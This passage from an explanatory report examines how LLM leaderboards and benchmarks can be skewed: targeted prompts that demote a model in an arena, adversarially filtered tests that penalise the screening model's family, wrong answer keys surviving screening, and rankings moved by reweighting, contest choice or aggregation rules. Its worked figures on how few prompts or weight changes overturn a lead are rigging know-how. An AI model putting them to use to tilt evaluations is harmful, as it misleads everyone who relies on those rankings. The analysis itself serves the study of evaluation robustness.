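|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 39 |

A model that falls 13 points could drop several places where ratings are close together and none where they are far apart. With 500 added prompts, a model that fails on all of them loses only about 2 points. The rank changes that Fleisig and colleagues saw at that level therefore probably involved models with nearly equal ratings, or languages in which the favoured model had an unusually large share of the copied battles.

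In an arena, a prompt lowers a strong model's rating most when it makes the model lose to a weak one. In the sum above, a defeat pulls the loser's rating down in proportion to the probability that it would win, so the pull is 0.5 in an even match and 0.95 for a model with a 95% chance of winning. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a search for the votes that most affected first place. Removing only two of 57,477 votes put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In those two votes, the second-placed version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A stronger model, used as a judge, classed both votes as atypical.

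Two defeats mattered that much only because the leaders were almost level. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested how many battles they would have to add to the same dataset to change the leader. They estimated how each possible battle would affect the ratings, added the most effective ones, and refitted the rating model to check. Nine battles, or about 0.02% of the data, were enough, even when they could choose only which two models met and had to let the higher-rated one win.

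The site picks the two models, and someone who writes prompts can only influence the result. Nine is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of how many prompts it would take. But the study confirms that the search works for demotion. Oyarhoseini and colleagues report that their method promotes or demotes a specific model with fewer changes than earlier vote-rigging methods needed. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards (2025)* estimates, from an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, that demoting a competitor takes roughly a thousand false votes.

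Other leaderboards were much harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found no way to change the leader by adding up to 5% more battles on Vision Arena, which compares models on images, or WebDev Arena, which compares them on building websites. The same was true of MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges. Huang and colleagues had also found MT-Bench the most robust of the language-model rankings they checked, since they had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the leader. They credit the quality of its questions and judges, which may be right. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that wider gaps between models make a ranking harder to overturn. The data don't show which explanation is correct, or whether both are.

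Reporting uncertainty would also reduce the effect of small changes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their tests with a stricter criterion, counting one model as having overtaken another only when their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average, but some rankings still flipped within the 5% limit.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Gemini experiment with newer models or published a test of targeted prompts on a live leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues say they avoided interfering with the live rankings for ethical reasons. Every experiment above reused recorded results or assumed what new results would be. A live test would mostly show whether a weakness found in old battles persists when different people ask different questions in the same category.

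### When developers chase the rating

So far the models have stayed fixed while the prompts changed. In practice, developers train their next models to do well on leaderboards, so a skewed set of prompts could also influence what they build. Liu and colleagues explored this with a simulation because they couldn't rerun the development of real language models.

The simulation has several separate skills. A model is a list of strengths $m$, one per skill, and a prompt is a list of weights $p$ that add up to 1. When models $i$ and $j$ meet on a prompt, the payoff to $i$ is

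$$u=p\cdot(m_i-m_j),$$

which is the difference in their strengths, weighted by how much the prompt calls for each skill. At every step, the program builds a new model by adding up random improvements until the model tops the ranking. In one version the prompts never change. In the other, the program also adds a prompt at every step, by generating 64 candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest separability.

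Under Elo, the models became narrower as the simulation went on. Liu and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the average model's skills, which is high when strength is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. Entropy declined consistently over 32 runs. It declined more steeply when the program added prompts, and the prompts became narrower too.

This happens because the most common skill in the prompts counts most toward the average. Suppose the prompts' average weights are 0.5 for coding, 0.3 for writing and 0.2 for translation. One unit of improvement in coding then raises a model's average payoff by 0.5, while the same improvement in translation raises it by 0.2. A developer who cares only about the rating will always work on coding, even if the extra coding prompts were added by accident.

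Choosing prompts by separability then makes the imbalance worse. A prompt separates models best if it tests the skill they differ in most. If some models have been specialising in coding, they differ most in coding, so the program adds more coding prompts and the reward for specialising rises again. In the run that Liu and colleagues illustrate, both models and prompts ended up concentrated on a single skill. When equilibrium ratings replaced Elo, both stayed varied.

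The program in this simulation picked prompts that distinguish between models, as a well-meaning maintainer might, and did not target any particular model. If someone added prompts to lower the rating of a model that is weak at translation, then by the same logic every developer who follows the leaderboard would probably gain a reason to work on translation. That effect could outlast the targeted model. This is an inference from the simulation, not one of its results.

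The simulation leaves out at least two things that would slow the narrowing in the real world. Its skills are entirely separate, but training a real model on code may also help it with mathematics. Its developers care only about ratings, but real companies also have customers who complain when a model gets worse at something.

A second simulation gives more mixed results. Marris and colleagues replaced language models with strategies for playing small games. They started with eight random strategies per player. In each round, they rated the strategies, discarded the worst quarter and added new random ones. They then measured how far the surviving population was from an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by switching strategy. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, selecting by either average payoff or the clone-invariant rating that the paper introduces brought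 the population closer to equilibrium. In a game where gains and losses were not strictly opposed, only the clone-invariant rating did. Selecting by an average is therefore not always harmful, though random game strategies are very different from language models.

### Skewed prompts in later tests

Added prompts can also affect models that weren't on the leaderboard at the time. Fleisig and colleagues note that people may reuse an arena's prompts to evaluate new models offline, and that prompts chosen to favour one model will then favour similar models. Prompts chosen to lower a model's rating would presumably also disadvantage models that share its weaknesses, including its successors from the same developer.

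New benchmarks already routinely reuse prompts from older ones. Arena-Hard draws on live Chatbot Arena prompts, so the 500 questions that Liu and colleagues started from came from an open arena. Whether a skew carries over to the new test depends on how its makers select the old prompts. A random sample keeps the skew in full. Removing duplicates takes out literal copies but leaves differently worded questions on the same topic. Selecting for separability would tend to discard prompts that only the target model fails, because they separate few pairs of models, but it could keep prompts that the target and half of its rivals fail.

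Added prompts also have more influence in a fixed set than in an arena, because the target model has to answer every one of them.

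## Is a test built from one model's mistakes unfair to that model?

A test built from one model's mistakes is usually unfair to that model, in the sense that the model does worse on it than equally good models do. Many benchmarks keep only questions that some model got wrong, because a test that every leading model passes can't distinguish between them. The model whose mistakes determine which questions are included is called the adversary model. Benchmark makers select for its mistakes just as someone trying to lower a target model's rating would select for the target's, though they mean the adversary model no harm. Their tests therefore show how this kind of selection affects a ranking.

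### Two ways to collect a model's mistakes

One way is to take a finished set of questions and remove the easy ones. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analyse an algorithm called AFLite that does this in rounds:

1. Train the adversary model briefly on a small sample of the data. Then use it to turn every question into a list of numbers that represents the question inside the model.
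2. Split the questions at random. Train a simple classifier to predict the answers in one part from these numbers, and test it on the other part. Repeat with many random splits.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of predictions for it that were right.
4. Remove the most predictable questions and return to step 2 with the rest. Stop when few questions score above a set threshold.

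The adversary model never sits the test itself. AFLite keeps the questions whose answers a simple classifier can't read off the adversary's internal numbers.

The other way is to have people write new questions and test them on the model as they go. A crowdworker writes a question, sees at once whether the adversary model gets it right, and has an incentive to find one it gets wrong. ANLI, a test of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), was built this way in three rounds. The adversary was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, and before each later round ANLI's makers trained the adversary on the questions from earlier rounds. AdversarialQA applies the method to reading comprehension, with separate sets of questions written against BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

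### Filtering the same tests with 18 different models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran the controlled version of the experiment. They filtered the same four tests with 18 different adversary models and compared the resulting rankings. The tests were MNLI and SNLI, which cover natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models came from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa and had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

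Phang and colleagues changed AFLite slightly so that the classifiers learned from training questions separate from the test. They removed a test question if at least 48 of 64 classifiers predicted its answer. In most cases the first round removed more than half the test. They then trained full versions of all 18 models separately and scored each one on every filtered test.

Filtering with a stronger adversary made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. Scores fell less on the two common-sense tests. The weakest models did a little better as the adversary got stronger, perhaps because filtering with a weak adversary removes the questions that weak models can answer.

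The models' ranking changed from one adversary to the next, even among models that did not share the adversary's base (the general-purpose model that developers train further for a task). Stronger models still tended to rank higher on the common-sense tests, but strong adversaries badly distorted the order on MNLI and SNLI.

Some of this is probably noise. With a strong adversary, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on those two tests, so the average gap between models with adjacent scores was 0.6 points. If 1,000 questions remained after filtering, the standard error of a 40% score would be about 1.5 points, more than twice that gap. Phang and colleagues suggest this explanation too, along with the less charitable one that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models.

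When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with an adversary that shared a model's base, that model fell several places out of 18. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, did not drop, and no model rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because a random reshuffle would lower the leaders, which can only move down, but would also raise some models from the middle. The evaluated models were separate copies that had taken no part in the filtering, so the penalty must come from something that models with the same base have in common.

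ANLI shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. About half the models scored at chance on its first round, and most did in the later rounds, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in those later rounds, scored markedly below chance. Guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so a model that does worse must be making systematic errors that the test has selected for. AdversarialQA also seemed to lower the adversaries' scores slightly more than other models' scores, though Phang and colleagues could compare only two adversaries on these tests and drew no firm conclusion. In the version they published a year later under the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, which alters existing questions, and again found that rankings depended heavily on the choice of adversary.

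Filtering also left questions on which people agreed less. Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree on the answer, so agreement couldn't fall below 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test and 73.2% on the questions that survived the strongest adversary. Questions removed in the first round had agreement of about 91%. The SNLI figures were almost the same. The models were therefore compared on questions that people dispute, and the study couldn't establish whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

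### Bad luck and real weakness

Some of the failures that screening collects are bad luck and won't recur. Because of this regression to the mean, the model's score on those questions rises on a second run, but it stays below what the model would score on fresh questions.

In the invented pool below, an adversary model and a rival are equally good. The new test consists of the questions that the adversary fails on one run, which are counted in the last column.

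| Type of question | Number | Adversary passes | Rival passes | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always pass | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Each passes half the time | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the adversary passes | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival passes | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both always fail | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 400 |

Both models score 60% on the pool, and would score about 60% on fresh questions of the same kind. The adversary's recorded score on the 400 kept questions is zero. If it answers them again, it passes about half of the 100 it had failed by chance, and scores 12.5%. The rival also passes about half of those, plus the 100 that only it can do, so it scores 37.5%.

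The 25-point gap comes entirely from questions that only the rival passes. If the two models always failed the same questions, selection would lower their scores equally. A model built on the same base as the adversary shares many of its stable mistakes, so it should score nearly as low, which fits what Phang and colleagues saw.

With an average margin of 0.25, adding a little over 80 questions to a 500-question benchmark overturns a 4-point lead, according to the formula given earlier. Even someone who never ran a rival could therefore do this.

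In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman, one of Phang's co-authors, calls the result a "ranking artifact", a predictable pattern in rankings that doesn't come from ability. Bowman says that the adversary, the model whose mistakes were used to build the test, scores zero by design, and that similar models score low. The absolute scores are meaningless too, since a test built from people's errors in the same way would suggest that some humans have no competence at all. The adversary's zero applies only to its recorded answers, because it scores slightly above zero on a second run. The objection to the ranking still holds, because it depends only on the gap between equally good models.

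### Tests screened against named models

The setup of the 2021 study is now outdated, including its practice of training a small model for each task. Screening questions against a model is more common than ever, but few recent benchmarks include a measurement of how it affects the models used for screening.

OpenAI's SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), each question writer saw answers from four OpenAI models and could continue only if at least one was wrong. For most of the work, all four were versions of GPT-4. The researchers recognised that this might make the test hard only for OpenAI's models, and tested Anthropic's Claude as a check. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, so they concluded that the set was probably hard for leading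 models in general.

That check rules out an extreme case but is little help in detecting a moderate penalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions, against 1% for GPT-4o. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right more often (44.5% against 38%), though it may have skipped the ones it found hardest. Measuring the penalty would require also giving both models the questions that the writers threw away. The screening was also mild, since a question could enter with three right answers out of four, which leaves plenty of questions that the adversaries can answer.

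*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes a reasoning test built by a stricter procedure. The test's makers revised or replaced each task until two reference models, both versions of Gemini, scored below 70%. They call this approach semi-adversarial and say they mostly used the two models only to measure difficulty. Because both models came from one developer, the test could easily be harder for Gemini than for equally good models from other developers.

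The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, which had 3,000 expert-level questions at its launch. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, screened questions against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. They accepted a question with a short exact answer only if every model got it wrong, but allowed one model to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The table gives their results on the text-only questions, which all seven models they evaluated could take.

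| Model | Took part in screening | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.9% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 7.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 9.4% |

Grok 2, which wasn't used to screen the questions, scored below three models that were, and o1 came second even though the questions were screened against it and two closely related models. But we have no scores on unscreened questions, so we can't tell whether o1 would have been well ahead of DeepSeek-R1 without the screening. The scores are also too low to be strong evidence. About a fifth of the questions are multiple choice with five or more options, so a model that guessed at random on those and failed everything else would get up to 4%. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to this kind of noise and warn against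 reading much into small changes near zero.

The newest large example is *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 prompts that are easy for people, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran each seed prompt four times on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A seed needed at least one error in those 20 runs to qualify. Even a prompt that all five models passed 98% of the time would qualify about one time in three.

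The low bar suits the purpose, because the test measures how consistently a model gets simple things right. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged only 86% when they had to pass all four prompts in a family, made up of a seed and three close variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on this stricter measure with 92.4%. Astra wasn't one of the screening models, but it is also newer than all of them, so its lead isn't evidence that the test penalized them.

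The families offer a good way to look for this penalty. The screening rule applied to the seeds, so a screening model that failed a seed for reasons specific to that prompt should do better on that seed's variants. If the five screening models improved more than other models from seeds to variants, the difference would be a fairly direct estimate of the penalty.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked for the opposite bias, in favor of the models used to select its questions. It kept harmful questions only if models from at least two of five families refused them. Since refusing is the safe response, this could inflate those families' scores. Three models from outside the five families averaged 6.17 out of 10. Claude and GPT models averaged well above that (8.81 and 8.75), Qwen models were about level, and Gemini and DeepSeek models were below. The paper found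 no systematic bias. This is evidence against a large effect, but a comparison with three unrelated models can't separate a modest bias from real differences in safety.

It is well established that, among small models of 2021, a test built from one model's mistakes penalized that model's family. The same penalty is plausible for current models but unmeasured, though the direction of the risk is clear enough. So far, developers have mostly taken this risk with their own models. OpenAI screened SimpleQA against its own models, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a Google benchmark, used Gemini. But a developer who screened a public test against only a competitor's model could describe the procedure in the same words.

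### Why screening collects wrong answer keys

A model that answers correctly still fails a question if the answer key is wrong. Screening therefore removes many sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones. If a share $e$ of the draft questions have wrong keys, and the adversary passes a share $a$ of the sound ones but never matches a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the questions it fails is

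$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 drafts, 20 of which have wrong keys.

| Adversary's pass rate on sound questions | Questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 510 | 4% |
| 80% | 216 | 9% |
| 95% | 69 | 29% |
| 99% | 30 | 67% |

When drafts are of the same quality, a better adversary leaves a test with a larger share of flawed items. This may partly explain why agreement between annotators fell as Phang and colleagues moved to stronger adversaries.

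For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and the models were marked wrong on about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and nearly all of those passed the model check, they would make up about 16% of the questions sent to reviewers. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The automatic grader also sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer, and the instructions asked reviewers to double-check that the model had really been wrong.

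Later audits found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers, though the questions all required several steps of reasoning and may not be typical. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) cites that finding, offers a corrected version of the exam, and measures how much the flaws bias reported accuracy. The exam had 2,500 questions by January 2026, when *A benchmark of expert level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) appeared. Artificial Analysis, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond in its main index.

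Checking answers independently helps a lot. For SimpleQA, a second person answered every question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions where the two answers agreed. A third person then answered a random 1,000, and Wei and colleagues used those answers to estimate an error rate of about 3%. Even so, in *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found enough incorrect labels, skewed topics and redundant questions to justify a cleaned set of 1,000.

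Wrong answer keys hurt some models more than others. If all the models give the true answer, they all lose the point, and the gaps between them shrink. But a key is often wrong because its author made a natural mistake, and a weaker model that makes the same mistake gets the point. Disputed questions can lower the adversary's score in a similar way. Bowman warns that the usual interfaces for writing adversarial questions make it easy to accidentally bias subjective judgments against the adversary. The writer needs the model to be wrong and is often the first to judge whether it was.

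### Screening against several models

There are still good reasons to build tests from failures. Phan and colleagues began their exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, which left almost no room to measure improvement. Le Bras and colleagues add that ordinary datasets contain giveaways, such as words that tend to occur with one label, which a model can use to score well without doing the task. Filtering cut the best model result on SNLI from 92% to 62% while people still did well, and models trained on filtered data did better on unfamiliar tests. Humanity's First Exam finds failures that matter to anyone who relies on a model and that most tests would miss. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind is now running a public hackathon with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

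Screening against several models keeps the headroom and spreads the penalty among them. If we keep only the questions in the invented pool that both models fail on one run, 250 remain, and each model scores 10% on a second run. If we keep every question that at least one model fails, 550 remain, and each model scores about 32%. Both rules correctly give the two equal models the same score.

The rules differ in the share of wrong answer keys among the questions they keep. Every model fails a question with a wrong key, so both rules keep it, but requiring all models to fail removes far more of the sound questions. If the pool contained a few wrong keys, their share would be more than twice as high under that rule as under the other. Humanity's Last Exam used something close to the all-models rule, and Humanity's First Exam used the other.

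A panel also has to be balanced. The panel for Humanity's First Exam had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI. Suppose a developer's models share a weakness that makes them fail a certain prompt 10% of the time, and nobody else's models fail it. If each model is run four times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 34% with one of the developer's models on the panel and 57% with two. Weaknesses peculiar to Google's or Anthropic's models were therefore more likely to enter the test than those peculiar to OpenAI's.

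Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries, or weighting questions by how different adversaries treat them, but note that this takes much more computing and still leaves too many disputed questions. They also advise against using the adversary's own score to measure how hard the test is. Bowman would go further and build benchmarks by deciding what to test, paying careful workers to collect representative examples, and checking those examples thoroughly, even if the test ends up smaller. Researchers would then use adversarial collection to find weaknesses worth studying, or use a person without the relevant expertise as the adversary, so that no model's mistakes shape the test.

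The screening panel can't include models that don't exist yet, so a model released later will tend to look better against the panel than it would on fresh questions. This hardly matters to a buyer comparing this month's models with each other, because buyers soon stop considering the models used for screening. It matters more for measuring progress, since part of the apparent improvement from the old models to the new ones comes from how the test was made.

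## How much do the weights and the aggregation rule matter?

Raising a prompt's weight has the same effect as copying it, as mentioned earlier, so a maintainer can lower a model's rating without adding anything. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ prompts of weight 1, and the maintainer adds $k$ copies of prompt $j$. If the recorded results carry over to the copies, the accuracy of model $m$ becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i s_{m,i}+k\,s_{m,j}}{N+k}.$$

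Raising the weight of prompt $j$ to $k+1$ gives the same expression, because the numerator then counts $s_{m,j}$ a total of $k+1$ times and the weights add up to $N+k$. The same argument applies to the mean win rate, which is also an average over prompts. It also applies to Bradley-Terry ratings, because a repeated comparison adds its term to the fit again, as Fleisig and colleagues point out.

Weights are more flexible than copies, since they can be fractions and can fall below 1. In the earlier benchmark of 500 prompts, the target model scores 80% and its rival 76%. The target passes 70 prompts that the rival fails, the rival passes 50 that the target fails, and the two models get the same result on the other 380. Reversing the target's lead with copies took 21 additions. A maintainer could instead reverse it without changing any weight by more than a fifth, by raising the weight of the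 50 prompts to 1.2 and lowering the weight of the 70 to 0.85. The rival would then earn 60 points from the 50 prompts, and the target would earn 59.5 from the 70.

No set of weights can put a rival ahead of the target if the target does better on every prompt. But weights attract less suspicion than a batch of odd prompts, because every average needs weights. Even a plain average of six test scores gives each question in a short test more influence than each question in a long one.

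### How far reweighting has moved rankings

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2 ranked models by their average on six tests. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed its results for 4,576 models. Two of the tests, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), order the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro still dropped the leader to fourth place and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

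A correlation over thousands of models mostly reflects the gap between weak and strong models, and shows little about the order of a few close competitors at the top. Removing MMLU-Pro also changes the weights of everything else. What MMLU-Pro and the test similar to it have in common made up a third of the average before the removal and makes up a fifth after it.

Sha and Zhao also drew random weights for the six tests from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 100%. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how close the weights are to equal. The average weight is 16.7%, and the middle column below gives the range within one standard deviation of it.

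| $\alpha$ | Usual weight of a test | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% to 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 10% to 23% | 19% |
| 1 | 3% to 31% | 38% |
| 0.1 | One or two tests dominate | 63% |

Moderate changes to the weights, which left most tests with between a tenth and a quarter of the total, replaced the leader about one time in five. At $\alpha=1$, 23 different models ranked first in at least one draw.

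Nobody chose these weights to hurt a particular model. Someone trying to hurt the leader would start by giving more weight to its worst test, and it ranked only 441st on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. But the top of this leaderboard was unusually crowded. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, which uses results from the same site, counts 4,507 models from 718 accounts, and many of these models are close variants of one another. A swap in rank between two such variants would hardly matter to anyone choosing a model.

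In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues reweighted single prompts instead of whole tests. They grouped prompts on which the same models tended to succeed, then either kept one prompt per group or weighted each prompt by its distance from the group's most typical member. Some models, all of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, moved by as much as five places in rankings of at most 14 models.

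Ailem and colleagues also tried 100,000 sets of purely random weights. On three of their four tests, a model's accuracy could change by up to 10%. Sampling error can explain changes of this size. Drawing weights this way is the same calculation as the Bayesian bootstrap, a common method for estimating that error. For a model that gets half of ANLI's 1,200 test prompts right, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws should lie about 12 points apart. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half the draws, which means they are practically tied. On the fourth test, which consists of news summaries, the order of any two models almost never reversed.

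The effects of random weights on a thousand separate prompts largely cancel out, but deliberate reweighting shifts the weights of many related prompts in the same direction, so its effects add up. The five-place shifts are therefore better evidence of what a maintainer could do.

### Choosing the contests

Some developers report a rating from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests for people. The rating comes from the model's rank among the human entrants. If the model would have finished in place $m$, its rating is the value of $r$ that solves

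$$m=\sum_i \frac{1}{1+10^{(r-r_i)/400}},$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of entrant $i$. Whoever reports the result chooses which contests to use, and thereby both the problems and the human opponents.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, tested five models from 2025 on two contests from each of the site's four divisions. DeepSeek v3.1's rating averaged 2,070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, even though Division 4 is easier. This is probably because strong humans rarely fail an easy problem, whereas a model sometimes does and then ranks behind many entrants with modest ratings.

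When every model enters the same contests, the choice of contests changes their order only if it affects some models more than others, as it did here. In Division 1, Kimi K2 averaged about 2,389 and DeepSeek scored 1,098 and 909 in its two contests, so DeepSeek trailed by nearly 1,400 points on average. In Division 4, Kimi averaged about 1,501 and DeepSeek trailed by about 550.

Much of this could be luck. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek solved a single problem on one run and none on another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points. Averaging over all eight contests reduces this variation, but MiniMax-M2's average still ranged from 1,483 to 1,832 over three runs. Changing the order in which Zheng and colleagues submitted a model's failed and successful attempts shifted its rating by up to 394 points, because Codeforces penalises failures that come before a success. Anyone who picks the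 contests, the run or the order after seeing the results can report a lower rating for a competitor while describing every step truthfully.

### Choosing the instructions

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so a computer can search or sort them by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with each text, and the main benchmark for them uses one instruction per task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used language models to help write about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks, then ran six small embedding models on all of them.

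Giving any one of the six models its best instruction on every task, and the other five their worst, put that model first, even if it normally came last. When the other models kept their default instructions instead, one model rose from fifth place to third.

This experiment varies the instructions, not the test items. A prompt added to a shared benchmark has the same wording for every model, so it can't favor one model over the rest by giving them different instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen describe their extreme case as an upper bound, relevant where one party controls every instruction, as in a selective write-up. A company that publishes a comparison with its competitors has that control. The milder case is more realistic for a public leaderboard, because contributors to this benchmark can set the instructions for their own models. Doing so raises a contributor's own model and lowers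 other models only when that model overtakes them in the ranking.

### Rules compared by training on the test

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* compares aggregation rules most directly, by calculating how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a model to first place. The calculation favours the developer by assuming that training raises the model's score to 100% on every chosen task and doesn't lower it on any other. It covers the mean, the mean win rate, the median, which ranks models by their middle score, and pairwise majority, which puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.

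The table gives the number of tasks that the typical (median) model would need.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate is hardest to rig on both benchmarks because it doesn't reward winning by a wide margin, while mean accuracy counts the whole jump to 100% on a subject the model trains on. Suppose the leader averages 80% across MMLU's 57 subjects and the developer's model averages 60%. The model is 57 × 0.20 = 11.4 points behind in total and gains 0.40 on each subject it trains on, so 29 subjects are enough to overtake the leader. Now suppose the leader beats 95% of the other models on a typical subject and the developer's model beats half. The total deficit is 57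 × 0.45, or about 25.7. Training on a subject lifts the model from the middle to the top, which raises its win rate there by 0.50 and lowers the leader's by about 0.05, so it needs about 47 subjects.

Under the median and pairwise majority, training on half the tasks is always enough, because the model then has a perfect score on half the benchmark. A model therefore never needs to train on more than 29 MMLU tasks or 12 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The typical model needs this maximum in three of the four cases.

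Models already near the top are more likely than the typical model to cheat their way to first place, and among them the rules differ less. On MMLU, training on at most five subjects could put 14% of the 22 models in first place under the mean, 9% under the median, and 5% under each of the other rules. That 5% is a single model, which must be the existing leader, since it needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard the shares are about 1% under the mean and the median, 0.5% under the mean win rate, and 0.3% under pairwise majority, so pairwise majority is the hardest to rig by this measure.

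### Why the comparison can reverse for added prompts

Training on a test improves one model's results on existing tasks. Adding prompts extends the test without changing any model's answers, much as an election organiser might add voters. An aggregation rule can resist training on the test but still be weak against added prompts.

When prompts are simply right or wrong, the advantage of the mean win rate disappears. Suppose $p$ of $M$ models pass a prompt and a tie counts as half a win. A model that passes beats $M-p$ others and ties with $p-1$, while a model that fails ties with $M-p-1$ and beats nobody. The difference between their win rates on that prompt is

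$$\frac{(M-p)+\tfrac12(p-1)-\tfrac12(M-p-1)}{M-1}=\frac{M}{2(M-1)}.$$

Passing a prompt is worth the same amount no matter how many models pass it, as it is under accuracy, so the two rules rank the models identically. The 21 added prompts that overturn a 4-point lead under one rule therefore also overturn it under the other.

If the benchmark calculates win rates for each subject, the mean win rate can be much easier to manipulate than the mean score. In another invented case, 22 models take a test with 57 subjects, and someone adds new subjects in which the rival comes first and the target model last. In one version, all the models score within one point of each other on each new subject, and in the other, the rival scores 50 points higher than the target.

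| Rule | Target's lead before the additions | Subjects needed if scores are close | Subjects needed if scores are far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 points | 229 | 5 |
| Mean win rate | 95% against 90% | 3 | 3 |
| Pairwise majority | Better on 40 of 57 subjects | 24 | 24 |

Under the mean, a subject on which the models barely differ barely matters. Under the mean win rate it counts in full, and three such subjects are enough to change the leader. Pairwise majority holds up well here, but only because the target starts with a comfortable 40 subjects to 17. If it led by 29 to 28, two new subjects would suffice. (Under the median, every two new subjects with low scores for the target move its middle score one step down its own sorted list, so the damage depends on how closely those scores are packed.)

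The result also depends on how the maintainer groups the new prompts into subjects. A win rate over subjects counts each subject once, which limits the damage from adding a thousand prompts to an existing subject. If the maintainer splits those prompts into ten new subjects instead, they count ten times, so the person who defines the subjects has as much influence as the person who writes the prompts.

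HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, has used both rules. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, HELM began with the mean win rate because its tests use different metrics, which are awkward to average. In 2025, its HELM Capabilities leaderboard used the mean score, partly because small variations in scores could affect win rates too much.

### Why Bradley-Terry behaves like the Borda count

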